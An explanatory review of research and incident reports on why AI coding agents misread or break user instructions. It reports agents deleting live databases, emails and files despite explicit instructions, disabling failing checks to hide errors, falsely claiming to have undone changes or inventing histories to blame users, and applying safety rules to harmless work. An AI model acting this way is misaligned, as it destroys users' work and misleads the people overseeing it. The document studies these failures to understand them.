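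The Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026) classified the reasons for users' negative feedback about coding assistants. Errors in carrying out the work accounted for 56.6 percent. Misunderstandings accounted for 21.1 percent, which is close to the 27 percent of episodes with misread intent, although the two studies used different categories. This figure includes misunderstandings of both clear and unclear requests, so it supports the view that misreadings are a minority of failures but doesn't show what causes them.

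### Why pushback is much more common than failure

SWE-chat has grown since Tang and colleagues used it, and by September 2026 it contained almost 18,000 sessions and 229,000 user messages from more than 700 projects. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) found that users of Claude Code pushed back after about 46 percent of their prompts. The figure was 50.2 percent including the times they interrupted the agent.

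The definition of pushback is very broad. It covers reports that something doesn't work, rejections of the agent's output, and corrections, so these numbers don't necessarily mean that agents misunderstand half of what people ask. A correction can be "I said X not Y", which suggests a misreading, or "actually, let's do X instead", which may only mean that the user has had a better idea.

Tang and colleagues found only about 5 episodes per 100 user messages in terminal sessions, many of which came from the earlier version of SWE-chat. They recorded a failure only if it materially held up the developer's work, and they could count several complaints about the same problem as one episode. The difference between 5 and 46 shows how much an estimate of agent failures can depend on what counts as a failure.

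The model that identified pushback was also fairly small. On 100 messages, it matched the agreed answers of two human annotators 79 percent of the time on whether a message was pushback and 67 percent of the time on its type. The annotators, working separately, had agreed with each other 94 and 89 percent of the time, respectively. The sample of users is unusual too, since about 16 percent of the sessions come from the company that makes the logging tool. Sessions in which the user abandoned everything the agent produced may not appear in the collection, so some of the worst failures are probably missing.

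Baumann and colleagues also found that Claude Code asked for clarification in about 3 percent of turns, and that users corrected it roughly fifteen times as often as it asked. More questions might not have prevented those corrections, because an agent that misreads an instruction everyone else finds clear may have no reason to ask.

When an agent asks about an unclear request, it may prevent a failure, and the request then never appears among the episodes. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looked at 500,000 completed turns in Claude Code. Of the times the agent stopped itself, 13 percent were to clarify a vague or incomplete request and 35 percent were to offer a choice between approaches. In a separate sample of 500,000 user interruptions, 32 percent were to supply missing technical context or corrections and 5 percent were to change the requirements. Claude assigned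 these reasons, and the 32 percent again includes both information the user had left out and mistakes by the agent.

### How the mix of failures changed

Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per user message fell, while broken constraints became a larger share of those that remained. A growing share doesn't necessarily mean that agents broke more constraints. If there were 20 failures per 100 messages and 30 percent were broken constraints, that would be 6 per 100. If failures later fell to 10 and the share rose to 45 percent, there would be only 4.5. (These numbers are invented.)

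The fall in the overall rate is hard to interpret because terminal sessions became more common over the period. Terminal sessions had about 5 episodes per 100 user messages, compared with 13 in editor sessions, so a move from editors to terminals would lower the rate even if agents hadn't improved. The trend that Tang and colleagues report amounts to a drop of about 12 episodes per 100 messages over the whole period, but on those averages even a complete switch would account for only about 8. Some of the fall may therefore reflect better agents, though developers may also have changed how they used the agents.

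The rise in broken constraints as a share of failures is better supported, because it appeared in editor and terminal sessions separately. Misreported work also grew as a share overall, but the growth wasn't statistically significant within either kind of session. The share of misread intent showed no clear trend in either. Tang and colleagues suggest that training has rewarded working code, which is easy to test, more than following a developer's particular rules. That would explain why faulty code became a smaller share of failures, but they didn't test the explanation.

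In SWE-chat, the rate of pushback stayed roughly stable from January to September 2026. This is consistent with the earlier decline, since the periods only partly overlap and much pushback isn't a response to a failure. Users may also ask for more as agents improve, so they might keep correcting them just as often.

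## What incident and bug reports show

In the coding sessions that Tang and colleagues studied, most failures wasted developers' time and somewhat reduced their trust in the agent. Serious damage is easier to find in bug reports and news stories, because people tend to publicise mistakes that destroy their work. These reports often describe an instruction that looks clear, but they rarely include the rest of the agent's context.

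### Bug reports from coding tools

In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) started with 16,586 issues about 13 coding models and tools, including Claude Code. Issues are public reports of faults and requests on the code-hosting site GitHub. Three language models voted on which issues described a safety failure, meaning unintended harm during ordinary work with no attacker involved. Three people then read the remaining 789 issues and kept 547, removing setup errors, feature requests and bugs with no practical effect.

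Each issue could receive several of 33 labels, since an agent may edit a forbidden file and then report that it has undone the change. Two annotators practised on 100 issues, then independently labelled test sets of 30 and 39. Their agreement with the first author, corrected for chance, was nearly perfect (0.93 and 1.00). That is much higher than the 65 percent agreement on causes in Tang and colleagues' study, but these annotators had just learned the scheme from its main author, and it is easier to agree on what an agent did than on why.

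The table gives the labels closest to the errors in the invoice example.

| Label | Issues | Share of 547 | Errors it could include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint or instruction violation | 221 | 40.4% | Misreadings, violations and neglected instructions |
| Contextual forgetting | 89 | 16.3% | Context loss and context interference |
| Invented functions or other interfaces | 10 | 1.8% | Invented referents |
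| Invented software packages | 1 | 0.2% | Invented referents |
| Invented files, folders or settings on the user's machine | 1 | 0.2% | Invented referents |

The 221 violations are weaker evidence than they seem that agents go wrong on clear instructions, because people who report a bug often leave out the exact prompt, sometimes for privacy. Al Hasan and Biswas therefore did not try to infer what users had meant, and they use "user intent" only for the type of task, such as fixing a bug or changing a configuration. They count any failure to follow a constraint that the user stated as a violation, so their violations, like Tang and colleagues' broken constraints, can include misreadings.

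Even when a report quotes the prompt, people may disagree about whether it was clear. One developer told Claude Sonnet 4.5, "Do NOT modify any existing code, only ADD new code." The agent edited a configuration file, and the system no longer started. Most programmers would probably say the agent broke the rule, since changing a setting can stop a program as easily as changing a line of code. But some people don't count settings as code, and only a reader test would show how many.

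Another developer asked Claude Code to set up cloud services for a 35-megabyte development dataset. The agent chose a database that cost $375 a month, and the developer found out six months later from a bill for $2,400, when about $30 should have covered it. If the developer set no budget, the instruction was underspecified, but few engineers would rent an enterprise database for so little data. A person would have assumed that costs should stay in proportion, just as they would have assumed that the car needs to be at the car wash.

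### Causes that the researchers assigned

Al Hasan and Biswas also labelled each issue with one or more contributing factors. The most common, in 244 issues (44.6 percent), was "instruction prioritization failure", in which an agent favours its main task over a constraint. The others were neglect of security risks (25.8 percent), hallucination (24.9 percent), badly configured tools (24.5 percent), shortcuts that hide an error without fixing it (22.3 percent), failure to retrieve earlier information (19.2 percent) and safety rules applied to harmless work (2.7 percent).

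The researchers decided not to judge what the prompts meant, so the absence of unclear instructions from the list doesn't show that such instructions were rare. The study therefore can't provide a second estimate to compare with Tang and colleagues' 15 percent.

The researchers explain the largest factor by saying that a model's attention favours rewriting code and drops prohibitions such as "do not modify the database". The experiments on interference make this plausible, but nobody measured attention in these incidents, and public reports rarely include a full record of the agent's steps. In a sample of 15 issues, the researchers attributed 9 to the model and 6 to the software around it. The sample is too small to estimate a proportion, but some apparent disobedience may originate in that software.

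The shortcuts in these reports resemble what agents did under goal pressure in experiments. An agent asked to fix mismatched data types disabled the failing checks and left notes saying the work still had to be done. This reduced the errors without solving the problem. A bug report can document this kind of evasion fairly well because anyone can inspect the disabled code, but it can't establish whether the agent thought hiding the errors was an acceptable way to do the task.

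"Contextual forgetting", like Tang and colleagues' "context loss", doesn't separate loss from interference. In one example, an agent relied on eight-day-old notes instead of checking the live program, concluded that a working login system was broken, and proposed to rebuild it. This error is closer to interference than to loss, because the agent relied too heavily on old information and no summary had dropped an instruction.

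Reports of contextual forgetting fell from 22 in September 2025 to 5 in January 2026. Contextual forgetting also fell as a share of all labels, from about 16 percent in October to 4 percent in December, so variation in the total number of labels doesn't explain the decline. Al Hasan and Biswas suggest that models with larger context windows may be responsible, but they couldn't check because the reports don't consistently include the model version.

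### Why invented things are rare in bug reports

At most 12 of the 547 issues (2.2 percent) are labeled as involving an invented interface, package or environment, although models made up identifiers far more often in laboratory tests. A likely reason is that many inventions do little visible harm. When an agent calls a function that doesn't exist, the program usually fails at once, and the developer can correct the call without reporting it. A made-up identifier such as "BOND-1" may go unnoticed. The study selected for harm that somebody noticed, and the researchers rated the severity of 326 incidents as high or critical.

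Invention may also have contributed to more incidents than those 12. The hallucination factor applies to 136 issues and includes false beliefs about files, variables and plans, but not all of these involve an invented referent. For example, the agent that believed the login system was broken was wrong about a real system and based its belief on an outdated source.

### A registry of agent incidents

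*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) covers more than coding tools. The researchers searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, court records and the press, and merged duplicate reports, which reduced 602 candidates to 487 records. Every record has a source and a supporting quotation. The quotation proves that somebody made the claim, but not that every detail of it is correct.

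Most records in the registry concern security. Of these, 285 describe weaknesses that researchers disclosed or attacks they demonstrated, and another 110 describe attacks or attempted attacks outside the laboratory. Only 92 records describe failures without an attacker, and 87 of those failures caused real harm. Cases of misread instructions are most likely to be among these 92.

The registry marks a field as unknown when the source doesn't settle it. All 487 records list the agent's available tools as unknown, and 390 don't show whether a safeguard worked. None of the fields that Kumar and colleagues describe records the wording of the user's instruction. Anyone who wanted to show the instruction to independent readers would have to look for it in the original source, which may not include it.

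A second reviewer checked every record but could see the existing labels, so the review does not show how often two people would independently classify an incident the same way. Kumar and colleagues also warn against calculating failure rates from the registry, because it does not count agents that ran without incident and the number of records from each source depends on how much that source publishes. Removing the ten largest sources from one group of records raised the share with real harm from 24 to 40 percent. The registry is useful for finding cases, but each one then needs closer examination.

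### Two instructions not to act

In July 2025, a coding agent on Replit, a platform for building software, reportedly deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period in which nobody should change the system. According to the registry, the user had repeatedly told the agent not to make changes. Human readers would almost certainly agree that these instructions ruled out deleting a database, even if "code freeze" alone could be read as covering only code.

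It is less certain whether the agent lost the instructions in a long session, neglected them while they were still in its context, or understood them and overrode them. The instructions were repeated, so the agent is somewhat less likely to have lost them, unless all the reminders came before a summary that left them out. The registry's short description doesn't mention a task that the freeze prevented the agent from finishing, so it doesn't establish that the agent was under goal pressure. Researchers have since rebuilt the case so that they can vary such conditions.

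Replit's agent issued several consequential commands without asking for approval of each one. Requiring approval before the deletion might have prevented it, whichever explanation is right.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of AI safety and alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked an AI assistant called OpenClaw to check her inbox and suggest emails to archive or delete. The column *AI doesn't think like a human* (2026) quotes her as adding, "Don't take action until I tell you to." OpenClaw began deleting emails without her approval. Both instructions are clear, and together they mean that OpenClaw should list suggestions and wait.

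Yue explained that the same arrangement had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. She said her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the resulting summary left out her instruction. If so, this was context loss and may not have been a misreading. If the summary kept the job of clearing out the inbox but left out the condition, a person who saw only the summary might have started deleting too.

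The contrast between the two inboxes supports Yue's explanation, but the inboxes may have differed in more than size. The column doesn't reproduce the summary, so readers can't check whether the condition had disappeared from it. The incident closely resembles the example from *Lost in Context Compaction*, where readers can examine the summary.

Yue wrote "Stop don't do anything" from her phone, but OpenClaw kept deleting until she reached her computer. Context loss doesn't explain this, because the message was new and an earlier summary couldn't have removed it. Readers of her posts pointed out that she had written an ordinary sentence instead of a command such as "/stop". The harness may have held her message until the agent finished its current work, or the model may have received it and carried on. Distinguishing a delivery problem from a failure to obey would require a log of when each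 message reached the model.

### Two deletions that were not part of the task

In September 2026, a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports that the post is no longer online, but *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026) summarises it in detail.

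The developer had asked the agent to refresh a mirror, which is a copy of the project. The existing script couldn't update the copy in place, so the agent wrote a new one that deleted the old copy first. That copy contained 614 junctions, which look like ordinary folders in Windows but lead to a different location on the disk. The agent's script followed them into the live project and deleted files there. According to its log, the script deleted 55,550 files, of which 7,332 belonged to the old copy. The developer identified the other 48,218 as working files. The script also damaged the local history that the developer might have used to restore them, and the developer had no up-to-date copy elsewhere.

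The exact instruction is uncertain. Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, reports that the developer had explicitly limited the agent to a test copy. Antipov doesn't mention such a limit, and neither does SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, which describes the job as rebuilding a testing environment. Having several articles adds little certainty, because the story rests on one developer's post and Antipov found no independent confirmation of the loss. Even without an explicit limit, anyone asked to refresh a copy would understand that the original should be left intact.

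None of the four errors fits this case well. The agent seems to have understood which copy to replace, but its script treated the junctions as part of that copy. The junctions existed, so they weren't invented referents. The failure would probably count as faulty code under Tang and colleagues' scheme, perhaps because the agent acted before checking the state of the project. If the agent already believed it was deleting only the copy, a stronger warning to touch nothing else would have made little difference.

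Restricting which folders the agent's commands could reach would have been better protection. Claude Code has a built-in sandbox for this, but Antipov notes that it doesn't work on Windows without an additional Linux component. With a separate backup, the same mistake would also have done much less damage.

In early November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber pages. Claude deleted a year of constitutional law notes and his current syllabus, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages*. Baude recovered the files through Dropbox, and Cross notes that Claude could not reach the versions stored there.

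Nobody would take a request to renumber pages as permission to delete the notes, so the instruction was clear on that point however Baude phrased it. It is harder to tell why Claude deleted them. Claude might have made renumbered copies and then removed the wrong files, or mistaken the originals for leftovers from its own work. In either case, it would have understood the request but made an error in carrying it out. It could also have misread the request as including tidying the folder. These are guesses, and the outcome is the same in each case.

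### The evidence needed to choose an explanation

The table lists the main explanations that remain possible in each case, and the evidence that would help an investigator choose between them.

| Case | Explanations still possible | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Replit's database | Instructions lost, neglected or knowingly overridden | The context just before the deletion and the agent's plan |
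| Yue's emails | Condition lost in compaction, or kept and neglected | The summary and the times at which messages arrived |
| The 48,218 files | A false belief about the folders, or a mistake in writing the script | The script and any checks the agent made first |
| Baude's notes | The wrong files removed, or a wider reading of "renumber" | The command that removed them and the plan before it |

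Companies may keep this kind of evidence private. In December 2025, an agent deleted and recreated an important environment at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, after an engineer approved the action. AWS declined to say what the agent had asked or what the engineer had replied, according to *AI doesn’t think like a human*. Without those messages, nobody outside the company can judge whether the approval was ambiguous.

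Even full records of these cases would not show how often such errors happen. People don't file reports when an agent respects a code freeze, and a popular tool will attract more reports than an obscure one even if it fails less often. Most of the incidents in Al Hasan and Biswas's study came from a few active projects such as Claude Code. They attribute this to the tools' popularity and busy issue pages.

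Reporting may also distort the mix of errors. A developer who gave a vague instruction may accept part of the blame and never file a report, while one who wrote "do NOT modify" has an obvious complaint. After a failure, users may also remember their request as clearer than it was. Both effects would make failures on clear instructions look more common than they are. The 40 percent figure may therefore be too high, although it is close to the 38 percent of broken constraints in Tang and colleagues' sessions.

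### What an agent's apology can explain

The Russian radio station Говорит Москва reported in *Нейросеть Claude удалила годовые лекции профессора из Чикаго* that Baude returned from lunch to find a message in which Claude admitted its mistake. In a reply quoted by Tom's Hardware, Claude wrote, "You're right to be angry. I deleted your files through my own carelessness." The reply's opening sentence suggests that Claude was answering a complaint. "Carelessness" could describe almost any accidental deletion, so it doesn't help an investigator choose between the possible causes.

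In the September case, the agent told the developer to stop and read, and said that it had broken something, but the script had already finished. The warning was useful and the log supported it, but the agent described only the result and did not explain the cause.

Some explanations from agents are false. The agent that had edited the configuration file said it had reversed the change when it hadn't. In another of Al Hasan and Biswas's cases, an agent made up a history of changes to explain a crash, and later wrote that it had tried to blame the user. A third excused skipping a step by citing "visual scanning", an ability it didn't have. The researchers call such output "deception" or "fabrication", but use these words to describe what the agents wrote, without assuming that they intended to deceive.

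An agent's later admission isn't necessarily more accurate than its first explanation. The model generates both from the text in its context, which by then may include the user's own theory of what went wrong. Investigators can still use the claims they can check. When the agent with the mismatched data types admitted that it had been commenting out code, anyone could confirm this by opening the files. Its statement that it had been "taking shortcuts" is harder to verify, because the files don't show what led it to make the changes. To test that claim, an investigator would have to restore the session and rerun it under different conditions, which requires context that most reports leave out.

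## Experiments that rebuild incidents or leave details out of instructions

Researchers can test the explanation in an incident report without the original session by recreating the incident, running agents in the copy, and then removing the supposed cause. They can also delete details from a request and measure how much more often agents go wrong.

### The Replit deletion with and without its hazard

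*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes ROGUE-AI, a system in which AI agents find incident reports, check them against the most detailed source available, and build offline copies of the incidents. Each copy has a version with the hazard (the part of the environment named as the cause) and a control version without it.

The supposed cause of the Replit incident was that the agent's development work and the live site shared a database. In the experiment's copy of the incident, a user reports that the search for executives in a demo application is broken, and the system prompt declares a code freeze. The project includes a file explaining that the preview, test and live versions all use one database. Setting up the tests recreates the table of executives, so an agent that runs the tests to check its repair wipes 1,206 live records. The control version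 differs only in that the tests create their tables in a temporary database.

After each session, a program inspects the database to see whether the records survived, because agents often misreport what they did. The effect of the hazard is a subtraction:

effect = share of sessions with harm when the hazard is present − share when it is absent

The five models tested wiped the records in 7 of the 15 sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 control sessions. Luck is an unlikely explanation, because this split would occur only about 3 times in 1,000 if the shared database made no difference.

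Results varied widely between the models included in the average. GPT-5.6-luna wiped no records in 60 further sessions, and GPT-5.6-sol wiped none in three. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wiped the records in one of three sessions, so most of the harm must have come from the other two models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. When GPT-5.6-sol and Sonnet 4.6 ran inside their makers' own coding tools, both asked for permission and left the records alone.

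In the copy, an agent can understand the freeze and still run the tests, without realising that they change anything. This also suggests a different explanation for the deletion from the usual one, in which the agent ignored repeated instructions to change nothing. The agent would have been mistaken about the database, but would not have misread or violated the instructions. Wang and colleagues show that a shared database can lead to such a deletion, but they had no access to Replit's logs and so can't establish that the original agent made the same mistake.

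The builders could fill gaps in a report only with neutral details, not with rules, hints or pressure that the report didn't mention. This matters for questions about wording because one extra sentence could turn a test of a hazard into a test of an instruction. Before the main runs, a scripted reckless agent had to cause harm in the version with the hazard and never in the control.

### Which incidents happened again

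Of the 108 replications, 48 involve no attacker. In these, the five models caused harm in 20 to 31 percent of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1 percent of control sessions, which had the same task without the hazard.

Some well-known incidents did not recur when they were rebuilt. GPT-5.6-luna caused no harm in 30 sessions modelled on the deletion of Summer Yue's emails, or in another 30 modelled on the AWS environment that an agent deleted and recreated. This is weak evidence against the original accounts, because the reconstructions may have left out whatever mattered earlier in the original sessions.

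Other mistakes were very consistent. The same model caused harm in all 30 sessions in which a recursive deletion followed links, much as in the case of the 48,218 files. In another replication, iCloud had replaced a user's documents on the disk with empty placeholders. Agents copied the placeholders to a new folder and deleted the originals. Both commercial coding tools did this in every session.

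Across all the replications, including those with an attacker, differences between incidents explained 75 percent of the variation in harm rates, and differences between models explained only 2 percent. Newer models may still do better. On a subset of 63 replications, Claude Sonnet 5.5 caused harm in 12 percent of sessions, compared with 15 to 35 percent for the five main models. It also no longer made the mistake with the placeholders.

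### A catalogue without a category for unclear instructions

Wang and colleagues also classified the incidents by cause. Of the 72 that did real harm outside tests and demonstrations, 62 involved no attacker. The table lists the four most common causes among the 72.

| Cause | Incidents | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong target | 23 | Acting on the wrong database, folder, recipient or amount |
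| Unchecked authority | 21 | Taking a serious step that a human process would have confirmed or limited |
| Goal overreach | 10 | Leaving the scope of the task to reach the goal |
| Instruction disregard | 7 | Breaking an explicit rule, such as a code freeze |

The scheme can't show how many of these incidents began with an ambiguous instruction. When a report suggested several causes, the labellers chose the one closest to the agent's decision, so deleting the wrong database counts as "wrong target" even if the task was unclear. The 23 incidents don't set an upper limit on that number either, because an agent with unchecked authority did roughly what it was asked, and the request may have been vague.

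Only 10 percent of the incidents are labelled as instruction disregard, while broken constraints made up about 40 percent of failures in the coding sessions and bug reports. This gap may come more from differences in labelling than from how the agents behaved, because those studies could give one failure several labels, while this catalogue gives each incident a single cause. The choice of cause is also uncertain, since a model that relabelled the 72 incidents without seeing the first labels chose the same cause for 55 of them.

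### Repeating a rule and naming a danger

To find out why agents took the harmful step, Wang and colleagues changed one element of a replication at a time. For each model, they used the 7 to 11 replications in which it had most reliably caused harm, so the rates of harm are far higher than in the full set. Most of these replications involved no attacker.

| Change | Sessions with harm, range across the five models |
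|---|---|
| None | 85–98% |
| A neutral note after each tool result | 83–98% |
| A note that states the hazard | 58–82% |
| A note that states the hazard and its consequence | 2–62% |
| The rule repeated in the user's message | 67–80% |
| A safe way to do the task, not mentioned to the agent | 67–100% |
| The same safe way, named in the task | 17–60% |

The researchers could repeat a rule or mention a safe alternative only where the incident had one, so the rows don't all cover the same replications. The comparison between the notes is more reliable because the neutral note was as long as the one about the hazard and its consequence, so the extra text can't explain the improvement. In the Replit copy, the effective note told the agent that the tests drop the production database. For Sonnet 4.6, harm stayed at 58 percent when the note gave only the fact, and fell to 1 session in 40 when the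 note added the consequence.

Repeating "change nothing" does little for an agent that doesn't think of running tests as a change. Clarifying the rule, as in "change nothing, and don't run the tests", might have worked much better. The closest the experiment came to this was naming the safe way to do the task, which prevented a good deal of harm.

The warnings have a practical limit because someone has to know about a danger to warn about it. A company that knows its tests wipe the live database can give the tests another database instead.

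### Why individual sessions ended in harm

Wang and colleagues then examined 208 harmful sessions, some of which involved an attacker. They stopped each session just before the first harmful step and had the same model choose that step five more times. They then made a single edit, such as removing the request for the step, adding a warning or restating the rule, and repeated the test. An edit counted as a cause if it at least halved the harm, the 95 percent confidence intervals didn't overlap, and a neutral note didn't have the same effect.

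| Finding | Sessions |
|---|---|
| The task asked for the harmful step, or put pressure on the agent | 63 |
| The agent never saw the hazard | 53 |
| Restating the rule in the user's message at least halved the harm | 32 |
| The agent saw the hazard and acted anyway | 42 |

A session could have several causes, and at least one edit worked in 118 of the 208 sessions. No edit helped in the 42 sessions in the last row, not even a warning immediately before the step. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash account for 37 of those 42.

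The standard for a cause is strict, because with five choices per version the confidence intervals separate only if harm falls from five out of five to none. An edit that cut it from five to one would not count. The table must therefore be missing some causes, and a few of the agents that "acted anyway" may have responded to a warning only some of the time.

The earlier result was that a reminder left most harm in place on average, but it could still change the decision in particular sessions. Restating the rule worked in 32 sessions, including 13 of Sonnet 4.6's 34.

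These causes are hard to separate into bad instructions and bad reading. If the user asked for the harmful step and nothing in the context revealed the danger, a careful person might have taken the step too. Without a reader test, nobody knows how many of the sessions were misreadings. But in 64 of 164 harmful sessions by Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, an earlier tool result had shown the hazard, such as a list of files with a size of zero, and the agents never named it as a danger before acting.

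### When the instruction doesn't identify the target

The rebuilt incidents change the environment and mostly keep the request the same. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) varies the instruction instead. Its test, UnderSpecBench, has 69 families of tasks in running software systems, such as deleting an old branch of a project or restarting a service. Each family has 32 versions of the instruction, for a total of 2,208, and the files, tools and correct action stay the same within a family.

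The versions differ in how clearly they state the intended action (four levels), how precisely they identify its target (four levels), and whether the work takes place on a contained or a shared system (two levels). Descriptions of the target range from the name of one particular object to a phrase such as "the old one", which fits several. The agents ran without asking for approval, and a program compared the system before and after each run to identify what the agent had changed.

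The table covers only runs in which the agent acted, averaged over five combinations of model and harness.

| Result | Clearest target | Vaguest target | Clearest intent | Vaguest intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the right thing and nothing more | 67.9% | 8.6% | 50.9% | 29.4% |
| Acted on a wrong object | 9.6% | 75.1% | 31.9% | 50.4% |
| Did more than necessary | 31.4% | 87.0% | 47.3% | 66.3% |

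Agents acted slightly less often when the target was vague (59.5 percent of runs) than when it was clear (70.9 percent). Multiplying these rates by the shares in the table gives the risk of an agent changing a wrong object, which was about 7 percent across all runs with the clearest target and 45 percent with the vaguest. Most of the harm from vague wording came from agents failing to identify the object.

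Nearly a third of the actions went wrong even when the instructions named the target, but many of those instructions were vague about the intended action. The published averages don't separate out the runs in which the whole instruction was clear.

The harm a mistake could do had little effect on whether the agents acted. They acted in 65.5 percent of runs on contained systems and 64.0 percent of runs on shared ones. How often they exceeded the necessary scope did depend on the type of system. They did so in 60 percent of runs that involved deployment and traffic, and in 77 percent of those that involved infrastructure and monitoring, where a local change can spread, compared with 14 to 38 percent in the other seven areas.

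As in the case of the two Danas, the agent lacked the answer because of the wording, but the wording doesn't explain why it guessed. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked a question in 44.5 percent of runs in Claude Code, while DeepSeek-v4 asked in 1.7 percent of runs in another harness, OpenCode. Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in OpenAI's own harness as in OpenCode, so the harness mattered too.

Ji and colleagues report that 55.8 to 67.8 percent of actions overstepped a boundary. The range drops to 27.0 to 46.3 percent when it includes runs in which the agent did nothing. Neither range estimates how often agents overstep at work, because the researchers made most of the instructions vague on purpose and the people who normally approve such actions were absent. Several of the models were also small, and larger ones may guess less.

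### When the details arrive later

In ordinary work, a user who starts with a vague request can add details later. *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) recreates this with 75 programming tasks that originally had complete instructions. A simulated user, modelled on demanding developers in the SWE-chat logs, introduces each task vaguely, looks at the agent's work and reveals the remaining requirements one at a time. The final program is graded with the same tests as in the original task.

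The table shows the share of tasks solved. In the last column, a more generic simulated user supplied requirements when the agent asked, usually in fewer messages.

| Model | Complete instruction | Demanding user | Generic user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.7% | 26.7% | 29.3% |
| GPT 5.5 | 48.0% | 24.7% | 29.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29.3% | 17.3% | 17.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.3% | 14.7% | 13.3% |
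| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.3% | 18.8% | 25.3% |

The success rates of the two strongest models roughly halved, but missing details explain only part of the drop. Their rates still fell by about 20 percentage points with the generic user, who shared the requirements more readily. A model also assigned one or more labels to each of 287 failed runs. Technical bugs and forgotten requirements each made up about a third of the labels. Misinterpretations and bad assumptions made up 14 percent, and requirements that the simulated user never mentioned made up another 12 percent.

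Many agents therefore received the missing detail and then lost track of it, which is closer to context interference or loss than to ambiguity. The labels can't show exactly what caused the drop, since agents given complete instructions also write bugs. The sample is also small, and Sonnet 4.6 did better with the generic user than with a complete instruction, probably by chance.

Strong agents can work out some details before the user supplies them. The best models' plans covered more than 80 percent of the hidden goals on some tasks, based only on the vague opening. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability directly with 64 software and research tasks. In its running example, a user whose checkout keeps timing out asks for a module that retries the payment. The project's logs show that a timed-out payment has usually gone through, so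 a simple retry charges the customer twice.

Each task had five requirements. The opening instruction covered two at most, and human experts checked that an agent could discover the rest from the project. Eight leading models still succeeded 53 to 67 percentage points less often than with full instructions. They scored 16 to 34 points higher when told to treat the instruction as partial evidence of what the user needed than when told to follow it literally.

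This makes it hard to assign blame for a missing detail. Either a better request or a look at the logs would have prevented the double charge. Liu and colleagues also read 100 real sessions from SWE-chat and found that 56 percent of opening instructions left out something the work later required. About half the useful requirements that users added later could have come from the project itself.

### Better wording compared with other remedies

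Faulty wording can cause much harm, as the results for vague targets show. But much harm would remain even if the wording were clearer, because in many of the rebuilt incidents the agent lacked a fact about the environment that the user may not have known either.

When the user does know the danger, mentioning it can help even if no human reader would need the reminder. In one task from *SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), an agent has to book a spa session for a client. One screen shows that she is pregnant and should avoid water above 38°C, and another shows that the session is in a 40°C hot tub. Two people who judged a sample of such tasks never chose to go ahead. General-purpose models such as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Kimi-K3 went ahead in 17.5 to 91.6 percent of runs. When the user's instruction included one sentence stating the conflict, the range fell to 1.1 to 22.0 percent. The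 sentence helped far less when it appeared in an email that the agent read on screen.

Without the sentence, the five configurations of models from Anthropic and OpenAI caused harm in at most 3.6 percent of runs, though three of them also left many harmless bookings unfinished. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) likewise found that safety warnings in a prompt reduced unsafe actions for most models, but the size of the reduction varied with the model and the kind of risk.

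Stating the limits of a task can work too. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code ordinary jobs, such as tidying a folder that also held the only copy of some passwords. Adding a paragraph that set out what the agent was allowed to do reduced how often it overstepped from 15.8 to 21.1 percent of 76 scenarios, depending on the model, to between 0 and 3.9 percent. For the one model the researchers checked on a larger set of scenarios, where other features of the tasks also varied, the reduction shrank from 17.1 to 2.6 percentage points.

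The harness made a bigger difference. Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7 percent of runs in Claude Code and 1.1 percent in OpenHands, which asks before continuing. Averaged over three models, agents in OpenHands also completed slightly more tasks. The two harnesses differ in other ways, so Qu and colleagues can't attribute the whole gap to whether the harness asks first.

Agents can ask only about gaps they notice. Huang and colleagues estimated how much answering their agents' questions would have helped. For each run in which an agent asked a question, they substituted its average result under complete instructions. The estimated success rate rose from 12.5 to 36.6 percent when the goal was missing, but only from 0 to 3.2 percent when a rule was missing, because agents rarely asked about rules they had no reason to suspect. The estimate assumes that users would answer fully and that agents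 would use the answers well.

Asking for approval before a consequential action doesn't depend on the agent noticing anything. In the replications by Wang and colleagues, none of the five models caused harm in their 27 sessions each when a simulated user had to confirm such actions, even in incidents with an attacker. The drawback was unfinished work, which varied by model. GPT-5.6-luna completed 7 of the 27 tasks, and Sonnet 4.6 completed 21.

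The simulated user was more careful than most people, approving only what had been requested in the task. Ji and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure that Claude Code users approve 93 percent of permission requests. Someone who approves almost everything would probably let an agent run the tests in the Replit copy, unless the request included a warning that the tests would wipe the live database. Wang and colleagues recommend keeping the live database's password out of the agent's reach, which would protect the records even if the user approved the tests.
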